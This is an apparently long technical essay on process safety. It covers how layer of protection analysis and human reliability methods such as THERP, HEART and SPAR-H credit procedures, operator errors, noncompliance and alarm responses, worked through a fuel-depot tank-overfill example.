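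The seals failed at most four times in a hundred, which would qualify them for a credit of ten if a low failure rate were enough. They receive no credit because they serve to keep the relief valve available, and every failure of a seal is a failure of that protection. Unreliability therefore cannot be the only reason for excluding administrative controls.

The double-counting premise still allows an assessor to count a procedure's benefit once. Bridges and colleagues agree that strong procedures, training, checklists and drills can reduce how often human error starts a sequence. If the new procedure cut filling mistakes from once in ten years to once in a hundred, the assessor could lower the initiating-event frequency to 0.01 per year. Treating the procedure as a layer with a PFD of 0.1 instead would give the same final answer, because the order of multiplication does not matter.

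Bridges and colleagues expect a plant that claims a better figure than the published ones to defend it statistically and in writing. With ordinary statistics, a depot would need about 300 tank-years without a mistake to be 95% confident that its rate of mistakes is below 0.01 per tank per year. A depot with ten tanks would need 30 years.

### One work group, one credit

If an operator's mistake starts the sequence, Primatech does not allow credit for a layer that relies on the same operator to correct it. Bridges and colleagues go further and do not let an assessor count any work group, such as an operations shift, more than once in a scenario. Giving the second task to a colleague on the same shift therefore doesn't usually help. People on one shift are short-staffed on the same nights and can share the same wrong belief about which tank is filling.

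Suppose two checks each miss one problem in ten. If they are independent, both miss it one time in a hundred. But if whatever makes the first check fail also makes the second one fail half the time, both miss it one time in twenty, and a claimed credit of 100 should be only 20.

Under this rule, the half-hourly dip earns no credit in the gauge scenario, however carefully the operators do it, because the shift has already earned its one credit by responding to the alarm. When the operator's own mistake starts the sequence, the alarm loses its credit as well. The result is then 0.1 a year multiplied by 0.01 for the trip, or 0.001 a year, a hundred times the target. HSE's review of early tank-overfill studies found that double-counting human tasks was a common failing.

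The rule makes sense, but hardware layers also share causes of failure, to varying degrees. The same technicians may maintain the gauge, the alarm and the trip. Bridges and colleagues concede that all the failure rates in a LOPA depend on the same management systems and so tend to change in the same direction. If assessors refused to credit layers with any shared cause, few plants could claim more than one. In practice they credit layers that share management but not layers that depend on the same shift, which is a reasonable distinction but still a convention.

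The line matters more as the calculated risk gets smaller. Bridges and colleagues consider any result below 0.0001 a year meaningless, because errors by the same operating and maintenance staff probably outweigh everything else at that level. They compare this with nuclear power, where licensing studies predicted one core meltdown per million reactor-years. They count five published meltdowns in about 9,000 reactor-years, or one in 1,800, and three more that they say were never published. The comparison is rough because it sets licensing calculations against accidents at every kind of reactor worldwide. But if they are roughly right, LOPA can't show that the depot meets its target of 0.00001 a year, whether or not the procedure counts.

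The work-group rule therefore bars a second credit for the same people. It does not bar human action by others.

### Missing failure rates

The lack of data is the weakest of the four premises as a permanent objection, because it results from a fault in company practice that companies could correct. Bridges and colleagues insist that a plant must validate and document a human action before it can be a layer, and they find that most companies test their equipment but have no programme for testing how people respond to critical alarms. The relief-valve studies show that plants can measure an administrative control by counting the closed valves.

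Testing an action does not always take many drills. About 30 realistic, unannounced ones without a failure would give 95% confidence that it fails less than one time in ten. Showing that a mistake happens less than once in a hundred years is much harder, because the plant has to wait for mistakes to happen rather than staging drills.

The same objection applies to much hardware. Many organisations take PFDs from handbooks and assume that the values hold on their own site, according to Bridges and colleagues, although a relief valve in clean gas performs very differently from one in acid. An assessor who rejects a procedure for lack of data should be just as suspicious of a trip whose PFD of 0.01 comes from a handbook.

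The depot could still use people to close its gap, provided they are not on the shift that answers the alarm. For example, a controller at the pipeline company, many miles away, could meter the petrol leaving the pumps and stop them once the agreed volume has gone. The controller would stop the transfer in time even if the tank gauge stuck halfway through, belongs to a different work group, and could take part in 30 drills over a couple of years. But the depot calculates the agreed volume from the room left in the tank, so if the gauge had already stuck by then, the volume would be wrong. The filling procedure would therefore need to require an operator to dip the tank by hand before every transfer.

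## How often people make errors in procedures or depart from them

Whether the depot can rely on an operator to dip the tank before every transfer depends on how often operators get such a step wrong and how often they knowingly skip it. Human reliability analysis (HRA) deals mainly with the errors. It estimates a human error probability, the chance that a person performs a given task wrongly on one occasion. Most HRA methods start from a base probability for a type of task and then adjust it for the conditions.

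### Three methods and one valve

The Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP) grew out of work on nuclear weapons assembly at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States. Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann published the full handbook for nuclear power plants in 1983. An analyst breaks a task into steps and looks up the probability of error for each one in tables. For example, an operator working through a long written list with boxes to tick has a 0.003 chance of missing any one item. Without the boxes the chance is 0.01, and if the operator has the list but doesn't use it, the chance is 0.05. Swain and Guttmann had few counts of real errors, so they relied heavily on judgement and on data from loosely similar tasks.

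The Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART) is quicker. *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles* (Bell and Williams, 2016) describes nine generic task types, each with a base probability of error, and 38 error-producing conditions, each with a maximum multiplier. Unfamiliarity with a task multiplies the chance of error by up to 17, time pressure by up to 11 and boredom by about 1.4. The assessor decides what proportion of each condition's maximum effect applies. If the proportion for time pressure is 20%, its multiplier is (11 − 1) × 0.2 + 1, or 3.

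David Gertman and colleagues at Idaho National Laboratory published SPAR-H in 2005 for the American nuclear regulator. It has only two base error probabilities, 0.01 for diagnosing a problem and 0.001 for carrying out an action. Analysts adjust these for eight factors, including available time, stress, experience and the quality of the procedures. The developers checked their values against older methods, including THERP, so agreement between SPAR-H and THERP is only weak evidence that either is right.

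Suppose an operator in the tank yard has to open one tank's inlet valve and might open the neighbouring tank's instead. In good conditions, the labels are clear, the valves are well apart, and the operator is experienced and has plenty of time. In poor conditions, the labels have faded, the valve is in a row of identical ones, and the operator is new and in a hurry.

| Method | Good conditions | Poor conditions |
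|---|---|---|
| THERP | 0.001 | 0.04 |
| HEART | 0.003 | 0.045 |
| SPAR-H | 0.001 | 0.06 |

THERP has a table for this mistake, which gives an error probability of 0.01 for a badly labelled valve among similar ones. THERP also applies a multiplier of 4 for a novice with a heavy workload. The HEART figure assumes 25% of the full effect of unfamiliarity (a multiplier of 5) and 20% of the full effect of time pressure (a multiplier of 3), and omits labelling for simplicity. SPAR-H applies multipliers of 10 for poor labelling, 2 for high stress and 3 for low experience, then reduces the product slightly, as it does whenever three or more factors are unfavourable.

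Under all three methods, the estimated probability of the mistake is at least 15 times as high in poor conditions. But the close agreement in the last column depends a lot on the choice of inputs. A second HEART assessor who judged both conditions to be half present would get 0.16. A SPAR-H analyst who treated the hurry as barely adequate time (a multiplier of 10) instead of as stress would get 0.23.

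Bell and Williams checked HEART's multipliers against 30 years of research. Williams devised HEART, so the check was not independent. They reviewed about 25,000 papers and other items, found 180 that met their criteria, and judged 32 of the 38 conditions fit for purpose. A condition passed if new evidence supported it or if no new evidence challenged it, so a condition could pass without any new support. The multiplier for having more people present than the task needs, now 1.2, rests on three studies. The newest found that learners failed their driving test more often with another learner in the car.

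They also added a multiplier for the time of day. People are most reliable at about four in the afternoon and least reliable at about three in the morning, a difference of a factor of about 2.4. Operators who fill a tank from a pipeline overnight are therefore working when they are least reliable.

### What a second checker adds

If two operators each make a mistake once in 100 times, and their mistakes are independent, both will make one once in 10,000 times. THERP is based on the assumption that the real chance is usually higher. The analyst picks one of five levels of dependence, based on factors such as how close together the two tasks are in time and place. Each level has a formula for the chance that the second task fails when the first already has. In these formulas, N is the second person's ordinary chance of error, here 0.01.

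| Dependence | Formula | Second person also errs | Both err |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 0.06 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 0.15 | 1 in 660 |
| High | (1 + N)/2 | 0.51 | 1 in 200 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 1 in 100 |

Each formula is a weighted average of N, the checker's error probability when working alone, and 1, which represents certain failure. At moderate dependence, certain failure has a weight of one-seventh, so even a checker who never made mistakes alone (N = 0) would miss one in seven of the first operator's errors. Such a check can reduce the error rate by at most a factor of seven, which is less than LOPA's smallest credit. Better training for the checker can't raise that limit. It rises only if the dependence is weakened, for example by having the checker measure the tank without seeing the first operator's figures.

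Yang and Park (2026) point out in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* that the handbook gave no technical basis for the weights and recommended revising them when data became available. Analysts have used them unchanged for over 40 years.

Yang and Park tried to estimate the weights from a simplified reactor simulator on which student operators raised the power from 2% to 50%. They used students because professionals hardly ever made mistakes on it. For eight pairs of actions, the weight on certain failure came out between about 20% and 100%, all above THERP's 14% for moderate dependence. But the counts are very small, and one of the 100% estimates comes from a single student out of 16, who failed one step and then the next. In every listed pair, at least one student failed both actions, and a pair without such a student would have scored zero. The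 results also concern one person doing two things in a row, so they provide little evidence about checks by a colleague.

### Predictions against real crews

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) supported a large test of human reliability analysis (HRA) methods at a full-scale reactor simulator in Halden, Norway. NRC's *The International HRA Empirical Study* (2014) compares the performance of 14 licensed crews with predictions from 13 teams of analysts, who did not know the results. The crews did not know the scenarios beforehand.

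In one scenario, the reactor's steam generators lost their water supply, and the crew had to start emergency cooling before the generators boiled dry. All ten crews in the results managed this in the basic version. In a harder version, the task and procedure were the same, but two of the three level readings the crews relied on had failed, and seven of the ten crews started cooling too late. The procedure did not correct for the misleading readings, and NRC observers noted crews so absorbed in the steps for restoring the water that they did not stop to question the levels.

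Many of the analysts underestimated the chance of failure on the hardest tasks. One team used a simplified form of THERP and assumed that crews would understand the situation once they entered the right procedure. The team predicted a failure probability of 0.025 for a task that every crew then failed.

In the other main scenario, a ruptured steam generator tube, predictions for a single task differed by up to a factor of 100, even after NRC set aside the highest and lowest. In the scenario with the lost water supply, they differed by a factor of ten or slightly more. *Model, Method, and Data Issues in Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, which draws on the same study, puts the scatter of calculations and results at nearly three digits and attributes it to unclear guidance, which leaves much to the analyst's knowledge and experience. No method was consistently cautious, so a plant cannot rule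 out underestimates by choosing a pessimistic method.

The international study did not test whether teams using the same method would agree, so it could not separate the effect of the method from that of the people using it. The follow-up, *The U.S. HRA Empirical Study*, gave the same methods to more than one team, and teams sharing a method still disagreed considerably. Results were better in an earlier British exercise, in which Barry Kirwan (1997) had 30 assessors use THERP, HEART or a third method to estimate error probabilities that he already knew. About 72% of the estimates were within a factor of ten of the true value. In LOPA, a factor of ten is one whole credit, so more than a quarter of the estimates were still wrong by a credit or more.

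The Halden results also cast doubt on THERP's treatment of dependence, this time because it may be too harsh. The seven crews that missed the deadline all started the emergency cooling later, before the reactor core was damaged. Most analysts had applied THERP's rules, which treat a first failure as making a second more likely, and their predictions were too pessimistic. Seven successes in seven attempts are weak evidence, since even a true failure rate of 0.3 would produce them about 8% of the time. But it is plausible that the crews recovered because the situation had changed and they had new information, which a colleague who rereads the same figures does not get.

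Small samples also make the estimates for easy tasks uncertain. When none of 14 crews fails, NRC's 90% range for the failure probability runs from 0.0001 to 0.13, so the result cannot distinguish a task that goes wrong once in a thousand times from one that goes wrong once in ten.

Newer methods try to treat diagnosis better. NRC's IDHEAS-ECA, for example, divides an action into detection, understanding, decision-making, execution and coordination between teams, and NRC staff have searched the research literature for error data to support the wider IDHEAS family of methods. This division should make analysts less likely to overlook the thinking operators do while following a procedure. However, nearly all of this work concerns nuclear control rooms, while operators in a tank yard have no simulator and often work alone.

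### Leaving the procedure aside

These methods mostly assume that people are trying to do the task as written. Noncompliance is a deliberate departure from a rule, and HSE's guide *Reducing Error and Influencing Behaviour* (1999) distinguishes three kinds:

- Routine departures have become the normal way of working. The shift no longer dips the tank because the gauge has always been right.
- Situational departures come from the circumstances of the job. The operator should dip the tank but is alone in the control room because a colleague is ill.
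- Exceptional departures are rare and happen when something has already gone wrong. An operator runs into a vapour cloud to close a valve, although the emergency procedure forbids it.

These types of noncompliance affect failure rates differently. Routine noncompliance can push the failure rate of a step towards 100%, and an assessor can discover it by watching a few ordinary transfers. Situational noncompliance is concentrated on short-staffed nights, when mistakes are also more likely. Exceptional noncompliance hardly affects a step in normal filling, but it can defeat an emergency procedure when the procedure is needed.

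Figures from the process industries are scarce and mostly self-reported. In the 1990s, the consultant David Embrey surveyed a large British petrochemical company and received about 400 replies from operators and managers. Roughly three-quarters said they used the procedures for tasks they considered critical to safety, but only about one in ten said they did for routine tasks. About seven in ten agreed that people preferred to rely on their own skill and experience, and about six in ten agreed that the job would not get done in time if everyone followed the procedures to the letter.

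More recent interviews with operators at high-risk facilities, reported in *Investigating Written Procedures in Process Safety* by Farzan Sasangohar, Camille Peres and colleagues (2018), produced similar findings. Experience and frequent practice made workers less inclined to consult the document, and some of the documents were out of date or awkward to use. Neither source gives the proportion of occasions on which workers skip a particular step, which is the figure an assessor would want. *A Systematic Review of Safety Violations in Industry* (Alper and Karsh, 2009) found only 13 studies that met its criteria, and together they identified 57 different predictors of noncompliance.

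THERP's tables allow a rough estimate of how this affects a step. Suppose that three-quarters of operators use the checklist and have a 0.003 chance of missing an item, while the rest work from memory and have a 0.05 chance. The average chance is then about 0.015, and those working from memory account for about 85% of the missed items. The estimate treats the share of people who say they use procedures as the share of occasions on which they do, which probably overstates how often they use them. On the other hand, some of those who work from memory know the task very well.

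Deliberately skipping a step can cause far more failures than honest mistakes do. If operators skip the dip on one transfer in 20 and otherwise get it wrong once in 1,000, the step fails about 5.1% of the time. Eliminating every honest mistake would reduce that only to 5%, so an assessor who works only on the wording of the procedure, the labels and the training addresses about one-fiftieth of the failures.

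Observers in other industries have found that people depart from procedures very often. A 2010 review of 96 hospital studies by Vicki Erasmus and colleagues found that staff cleaned their hands on a median of 40% of the occasions when the rules required it. They did so less often before touching a patient than afterwards. This may be because people follow a rule more readily when they feel the need for it. If so, operators would be more likely to skip a dip that nearly always confirms the gauge. However, hospital staff have to clean their hands dozens of times a shift, while a dip is required perhaps once, so the hospital figure should not be applied to the depot.

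Robert Helmreich (2000) reported in *On Error Management* that deliberate departures from procedure made up 54% of the errors observers recorded in airline cockpits, but that only 2% of those departures had any consequences. This helps explain why routine noncompliance lasts, since the crew saves a few minutes and almost always nothing goes wrong. Some researchers regard many departures as sensible adaptations to rules that don't fit the work.

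Noncompliance also undermines the second check. If a shift has stopped taking the dip seriously, the checker, who works the same shift, probably has too. The two operators' failures then have one cause, and THERP's complete dependence describes them better than any of the lower levels. Both signatures would still be in the log, so a supervisor reading it would see no sign of trouble.

### From one in ten to one in a thousand

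As with drills, the depot would need about 30 transfers without a failure to claim with 95% confidence that its dip fails no more than once in 10 transfers. It would need about 300 to claim once in 100, and about 3,000 to claim once in 1,000. At one transfer a day, 3,000 transfers would take more than eight years, and the operators, gauge and procedure are unlikely to stay the same for that long.

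A failure probability of 0.1 is reasonable for a clear, practised step under working supervision. Most of the tabulated values are well below 0.1, which leaves room for poor conditions and some noncompliance. But 0.1 does not hold under all conditions. The failure rate for the crews with two failed level readings was far above it, and the rate for a step that a shift habitually skips would be higher still.

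A value of 0.01 is within the range the tables give for good conditions, but using it here requires evidence from the plant itself. For that value to hold, deliberate omissions alone must stay below 1%. In the closest field data from process plants, people had left 1% to 4% of relief-valve isolation valves closed, even though the task is simple and its result is visible. Some plants do better, but an assessor should not assume 0.01 for a filling step just because the procedure is well written.

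The evidence for 0.001 is weaker. THERP and SPAR-H both use it for a simple action in good conditions, and it may well be right for an attentive person in those conditions. But for a plant to achieve that rate overall, fewer than one transfer in a thousand could involve a skipped dip, a faded label or a tired newcomer, and none of the simulator studies or surveys shows a plant doing so. Adding a second operator doesn't justify the figure either. At moderate dependence, two people who each err once in 100 times would both err once in 660 times, which is close to 0.001, but only if both actually do the work.

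The easiest first step for the depot is to count those omissions. It could compare the dip log for the last 300 transfers with the gate records for the tank yard, and see how many dips were logged for times when nobody was in the yard.

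## Where procedures do enter the calculation

Once the depot knows how often its operators make mistakes or skip steps, an assessor can use that figure without treating the filling procedure as a protection layer. A better procedure can make accident sequences start less often, shorten the time the plant spends in a state where a failure would be dangerous, and keep a trip or relief valve ready to work.

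### Mistakes per year

In its guidance on fuel tanks, HSE calculates how often a human error starts a sequence of events by multiplying the number of times a year people do the task by the probability that they get it wrong. For example, a weekly task with an error probability of 0.01 goes wrong 52 × 0.01 = 0.52 times a year. One error HSE considers is opening the wrong valve and so filling a tank with too little room.

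Suppose the depot makes 100 transfers a year and operators open the wrong valve in 1% of them. That is 100 × 0.01, or one misdirected transfer a year. The manager then turns the procedure into a checklist with boxes to tick, and supervisors make sure operators use it. If the error probability falls to 0.003, as THERP's tables suggest for missed items on a long list, the depot has 100 × 0.003, or 0.3 misdirected transfers a year.

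The depot can therefore expect seven fewer of these mistakes every ten years. This is a reduction by a factor of about 3.3, less than the factor of ten that the weakest protection layer earns, and it applies to only one cause of overflow. The table assumes that the neighbouring tank is always nearly full and that the trip fails once in 100 demands. The alarm earns credit only when the gauge fails, because the shift that opened the wrong valve would also have to respond to the alarm.

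| Cause of overflow | Old procedure | New procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Operator opens the wrong valve | 0.01 a year | 0.003 a year |
| Gauge fails during filling | 0.0001 a year | 0.0001 a year |

Even a perfect procedure would leave the depot at 0.0001 overflows a year, ten times its target, because the checklist does nothing about the gauge.

Rounding can hide the improvement or exaggerate it. On a logarithmic scale, 0.3 is almost halfway between 0.1 and 1. An assessor who rounds to the nearest power of ten gets 0.1 and a tenfold improvement, while one who rounds up gets 1 and no improvement. HSE wants error probabilities for initiating events to be conservative, which favours rounding up.

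Bridges and Clark (2011), in *LOPA and Human Reliability*, round up even further. One site recorded seven operator errors in four start-up procedures over six years. Four of the errors could have started an accident, so each procedure averaged about 0.17 such errors a year. The site entered this in its basic LOPA as one a year, which seems reasonable given so few errors. Bridges and Clark also warn against assuming 0.01 errors per step without site data, because few if any chemical plants have good enough working conditions. They put the rate during the Texas City start-up at roughly 0.2.

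The depot would struggle to prove the improvement from its own records. Even if the checklist works as hoped, there is about a 60% chance of at least one misdirected transfer in its first three years.

At a busier depot, the same improvement might not change the calculated risk. Suppose operators make 1,000 transfers a year, so the checklist reduces their mistakes from ten a year to three, and technicians test the trip annually. When a layer faces more than two demands per test interval, Bridges and colleagues stop multiplying the demand rate by the layer's probability of failure. They use the layer's own failure rate instead, which for this trip is 2 × 0.01 ÷ 1 year, or 0.02 a year. If the trip fails, an operator will probably make a mistake before the next test, with or without the checklist, so the estimate stays at 0.02 overflows a year.

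Assessors can justify much lower error probabilities where hardware limits what people can do. Ellis (2015), in *Human Dependency in Tanker Offloading Operations*, describes a British chemical site that receives two liquids by road, about one delivery of each per day. If a driver unloaded one into the other's tank, the mixture would release toxic gas. This would require an operator to misidentify the load and then miss the mistake at the tank, a team leader to miss it too, and the driver to connect the hose anyway. Ellis multiplies the four probabilities (0.001 × 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.05) to get one wrong delivery in four million, or about 0.0002 a year. Treating the errors as independent would have made the estimate roughly a thousand times lower.

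The estimate of one in four million is well below a proposed limit of one in 100,000 for tasks that depend only on people. Ellis justifies the lower figure on the grounds that the hose connections for the two liquids don't fit each other, so the driver would have to break the procedure by using an adaptor. The estimate is close to HSE's generic figure of one in ten million for an average site, but the site could never confirm it, since four million deliveries would take more than 5,000 years.

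### Conditions that must already exist

If the neighbouring tank has enough room during 80 of the depot's 100 transfers, opening the wrong valve is dangerous in only the other 20. HSE allows the assessor to count just those 20. The assessor could also count all 100 and multiply by 0.2 as an enabling condition. AIChE says in its summary of the 2014 guidelines that an enabling condition is neither a failure nor a protection layer.

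A procedure can lower this probability by limiting how long the condition lasts. Suppose a line connects two of the depot's tanks, and a pump that starts by mistake can overfill one of them only while that line is open. If operators leave the line open 10% of the time for convenience, and a new procedure reduces this to 2%, the calculated overfill frequency falls by a factor of five. If the procedure already requires them to close the line and somebody forgets, the assessor should treat the open line as a failure.

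The factor of five also assumes that the pump is no more likely to start by mistake while the line is open than at other times. To illustrate the problem, Bridges and colleagues use the example of a water pipe in Houston that has electric heating to stop it freezing. The heating loses power once a year, and the weather is below freezing for about one week in 52, a probability of 0.02. If power losses and freezing weather are unrelated, the pipe freezes 0.02 times a year.

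But freezing weather causes some power failures. Bridges and colleagues would then drop the 0.02 and use the full power-failure rate of once a year. That is a cautious upper limit, since the pipe won't freeze if the power fails in warm weather. The correct factor is the share of power failures that happen in freezing weather. If that share were a quarter, the pipe would freeze 0.25 times a year, about 12 times the original estimate.

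Start-up is a common condition of this kind, and it is rarely independent of human error. Bridges and Clark report that about half of major accidents in the chemical industry happen during start-up. If a plant spent 2% of its time starting up and had half its accidents then, each hour of start-up would be about 50 times as dangerous as an hour of normal running. An assessor who multiplied the yearly accident rate by 0.02 would badly underestimate the risk of start-up. A procedure that shortens start-up by rushing the operators could increase the risk. AIChE is also concerned that averaging the risk of a short, dangerous operation over a year can make it look acceptable, although it is high for anyone there at the time.

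Hidden failures also make calculations of time at risk unreliable. Suppose the depot has a poor gauge that sticks once a year, and the tank is filling 10% of the time. A gauge that sticks while the tank is idle looks normal and is still stuck when the next transfer begins. If nobody notices, every failure is dangerous, so the rate is one dangerous failure a year. Multiplying the failure rate by the fraction of time spent filling would wrongly give 0.1.

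AIChE allows a factor for time at risk only if the plant reliably finds such failures before the dangerous period begins, or if they are self-revealing. A dip before every transfer is one way to find them. If it misses one stuck gauge in ten, the dangerous failures are the 0.1 a year that occur during filling plus a tenth of the other 0.9, or about 0.19 a year. The dip therefore justifies most of the reduction. However, the shift that takes the dip also responds to the high alarm, so the assessor still has to consider whether the calculation relies on those operators twice.

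### Ignition, people nearby and whether to count them

A procedure can also affect some of the conditional modifiers, such as the probabilities that petrol ignites, that somebody is nearby and that the person dies. For example, it can keep people out of the tank yard during filling. (Training does not belong here, though some studies have claimed it.)

Bridges and colleagues allow a factor of 0.1 for an exclusion area that people occupy for less than an hour a day. They allow no reduction if human error started the sequence or if an operator enters the area to respond to an alarm. The depot's exclusion rule would therefore get no credit when an operator opens the wrong valve, or when somebody responds to the alarm by going to close a valve by hand. In one accident they describe, the problem arose at shift change, and two shifts of operators, mechanics, foremen and engineers were there trying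 to fix it.

AIChE permits enabling conditions and conditional modifiers where they match the company's risk criteria. If the target is a number of deaths per year, leaving out the probabilities of ignition and occupancy overstates the risk. If the company instead judges severity by how much petrol escapes, its severity scale may already allow for these probabilities, in which case including them would count them twice.

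Bridges and colleagues agree with that reasoning but still advise assessors in 2026 not to use either kind of factor. They have often seen analysts add such factors to "cook" a result that missed its target. They also object that many plants can't validate the factors or control changes that affect them.

Leaving these factors out altogether can overstate the risk. If power failures in Houston really were unrelated to the weather, omitting the 0.02 would overstate the frequency of frozen pipes by a factor of 50. Bridges and colleagues complain that companies overestimate risks and buy unnecessary safety systems, but their advice to avoid these factors would sometimes add to that problem. The advice is most convincing for factors that nobody can check. Weather records are hard to falsify, and a depot with gate records can count how often people enter its exclusion area, but without those records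 the 0.1 is a guess by someone who may need a lower number.

### What belongs to a protection layer

A procedure also affects the result when hardware depends on it. Dowell adds up the failure probabilities of everything inside a layer's boundary, including the human actions the layer needs.

A bund around petrol tanks can typically hold 110% of the largest tank's contents, but it will eventually overflow too if the pipeline keeps pumping, so somebody has to notice the petrol and stop the flow. If the wall fails once in 100 times and people fail to stop the flow in time once in ten, the layer as a whole fails about 11% of the time, mostly because of the human failures. Dowell asks whether an operator on rounds would notice the spill at night or in a snowstorm.

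Dowell criticises the international standard for trips on the same grounds, because its calculation covers the sensor, logic unit and shut-off valve but omits the chance that somebody left the trip bypassed. In his experience, very few systems rated SIL 2 or SIL 3 deliver more than SIL 1. He gives no counts, so his claim is better evidence that the problem exists than of how common it is.

The company studies of relief valves do provide counts. Adding a relief valve's own probability of failure on demand (PFD), 0.001 to 0.02, to the chance that somebody had left an isolation valve closed, 0.01 to 0.04, gives a combined PFD of 0.011 to 0.06. In 2013, a vessel ruptured at Williams's plant in Geismar, Louisiana, after a closed isolation valve had cut it off from its relief valve.

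Even the best case is slightly worse than 0.01, the usual screening value for a relief valve in AIChE's 2001 textbook. The method works in powers of ten, so the committee set the value at 0.1, the next cautious value. The isolation valves therefore reduce the relief valve's usual credit by nine-tenths.

If a relief valve has a PFD of 0.005 and its isolation valves are wrongly closed 3% of the time, the total PFD is 0.035. A relief valve five times as reliable would lower the total only to 0.031. A better procedure that kept the isolation valves from being wrongly closed more than 0.5% of the time, the committee's audit threshold, would lower it to 0.01. Within a layer's boundary, a procedure can improve reliability more than new hardware, although it can't make the layer more reliable than the relief valve itself.

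The auditor has to check the position of each valve, because the closed valves in the company studies were still tagged as sealed open. Dowell adds that periodic audits are useful for measuring the average but come too late to protect the vessel. If a technician leaves a valve closed in January and the audit is in June, the vessel has no relief for five months. He wants a second person to check the valves as soon as anyone moves them.

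### Captive keys and position interlocks

A captive key system physically enforces the order of operations. Where a vessel has two relief valves, for example, the key needed to close the isolation valve on one path can stay trapped in a lock on the other path until that path is open. An operator who forgets the sequence can't move the next valve out of order. CCPS's *Temporary Isolation of Relief Devices* calls these systems a highly effective way to manage the sequence.

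A site can also fit switches that detect whether the isolation valves are open and block start-up until they are. Another option is a three-way valve that always leaves a full path to one of two relief valves, even while someone switches between them. Each of these replaces most of the 0.01 to 0.04 chance of human error with the device's own chance of failure, which should be much smaller. The relief valve's credit can then be closer to its own reliability.

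In *Understanding Section 5, Data Table 5.35*, Johnson and Vis make the bolder claim that a captive key system easily earns two credits, a factor of 100. They work for a company that sells these systems, though they base the claim on a table in CCPS's 2015 guidelines. The claim is plausible where the lock itself stops the accident, such as by keeping an operator from opening a chamber that is still under pressure. A lock that only keeps a relief valve available earns no separate credit, for the same reason that the seals and tags earn none.

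These devices still depend partly on people. A spare key in a supervisor's desk defeats the sequence. A start-up interlock confirms that the isolation valves are open when the plant starts. But unless the switches also raise an alarm during normal running, a technician can later close a valve without anyone in the control room knowing.

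## When an operator's response to an alarm earns credit

An operator's response to a specific alarm can count as a protection layer. This is the main exception to the rule against crediting administrative controls, and it is why the response to the separate high alarm has a PFD of 0.1 in the earlier tank calculation.

Unlike the filling procedure as a whole, an alarm response has a definite start and a deadline. The alarm sounds after something has gone wrong, and the operator either stops the petrol before it reaches the rim or doesn't. A supervisor can stage the same alarm 30 times and count the failures. Nobody can do that for the whole procedure, because there is no single moment at which to test it.

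### What the plant has to provide

*Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs (beyond administrative controls)* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026) sets out what a site must do before it credits an operator's response to an alarm. The alarm must meet LOPA's usual test of independence, so an alarm displayed by a control system that the assessor has already credited generally doesn't qualify.

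The operator also needs written instructions for that alarm. These should give the immediate action, explain how to tell whether the alarm is real, and help the operator find and fix the cause. Everyone who might be on duty, including those who cover for illness and holidays, needs training in the response and must be physically capable of it. Bridges and Clark warn that some manual valves take several operators more than an hour to close, even with a valve wrench.

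The site then has to test the response, keep the results and audit the whole arrangement, typically after one year and then every five years. In one hazard study that Bridges and colleagues reproduce, operators had more than an hour after a low-level alarm to switch to another storage vessel. The study team still wanted the site to write the response down and have each operator practise it once a year before it counted as a valid layer.

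However, the method lets an assessor accept a PFD of 0.1 on expert judgement alone if the operator has at least 15 minutes, has explicit instructions, acts alone and can see whether the action worked. These conditions are sensible for screening, but an assessor could judge all four met without anyone having watched an operator close the valve.

### Fifteen minutes to close a valve

The time test adds up the time an operator needs to detect the problem, decide what to do and do it. Detection runs from the moment the level passes the alarm setting until somebody notices. The total must not exceed the maximum allowable response time, which ends when it is too late to prevent the accident. Bridges and colleagues usually want that limit to be no more than half the time the process allows. They also want it to be longer than 10 minutes if the operator has to go out into the plant, or 5 minutes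 if everything happens in the control room.

One approach sets the operator's decision time at 5 minutes for a clear alarm on a simple process and 10 minutes if the operator has to diagnose the cause. It uses fixed times because assessors' own estimates varied so much. It gives no credit in layer of protection analysis (LOPA) for a response to an unfamiliar fault.

Suppose the depot's alarm sounds when the petrol is half a metre below the rim, about 30 minutes before the tank overflows. Half of that time is 15 minutes. The other figures here are invented.

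| Minutes | Valve closed by hand in the tank yard | Valve closed from the control room |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 1 | 1 |
| Decision | 5 | 5 |
| Action | 8 | 1 |
| Total | 14 | 7 |
| Limit | 15 | 15 |

The manual response passes with a minute to spare. If the operator first has to work out which of several tanks is filling, the decision time rises to 10 minutes. The manual response then takes 19 minutes and fails, while the control-room response takes 12 and still passes. The depot could gain another half hour by setting the alarm half a metre lower, but the alarm might then sound during ordinary fills, and operators would learn to ignore it.

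### Why the credit usually stops at ten

Bridges and Clark estimate that operators fail to respond correctly about 5% of the time when all working conditions are good. LOPA uses a rounded-up failure probability of 0.1. HSE also considers 0.1 typical of a well-designed system. It accepts that 0.01 may be achievable, but only where the company has taken exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training and keeps checking them.

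HSE's guidance for inspectors, *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, treats the sensor, the alarm, the operator and the equipment the operator uses as one function, so the credit depends on the reliability of all of them. If the sensor and alarm together fail 3% of the time, the operator 5% and the valve 2%, the function as a whole fails about 10% of the time. That leaves no margin if the function is credited with a failure probability of 0.1.

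A company that claims a probability of failure on demand below 0.1 has to treat the whole function, including the operator, as a safety instrumented system. Few ordinary control-room alarms would meet HSE's expectations for such a system: the alarm should be built to SIL 1 or SIL 2, be independent of the process control system and stay on view while it is active, and the response should be "simple, obvious and invariant".

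The ceiling is still partly a convention. Bridges and Clark analyze an alarm on a tank of monomer, a raw material for plastics that can react violently if it overheats. They calculate a PFD of 0.047 when a control-room operator has to contact a field operator, who then turns on a water spray. If the control-room operator can start the spray directly and watch it on video, the PFD falls to 0.005, and they accept 0.01 for that response. They also say that basic LOPA normally allows a PFD no lower than 0.1, and that lower values need a full human reliability analysis.

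Companies also differ in how much credit they allow for alarms, from none to a factor of 100, according to *Benchmarking Industry Practices for the Use of Alarms As Safeguards* (2013), a conference presentation.

### What a yearly drill is worth

Bridges and colleagues also offer a formula for estimating an operator's chance of failure. It is their consultancy's own method, which adapts SPAR-H using the firm's internal data, and they report no independent test of it. In the formula, *n* is the number of times a year an operator practises the response, counting both drills and real alarms:

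PFD = 0.0008 × [(250/*n*)^0.6 + 0.4 × (*n*/1000)^2] × multipliers for working conditions

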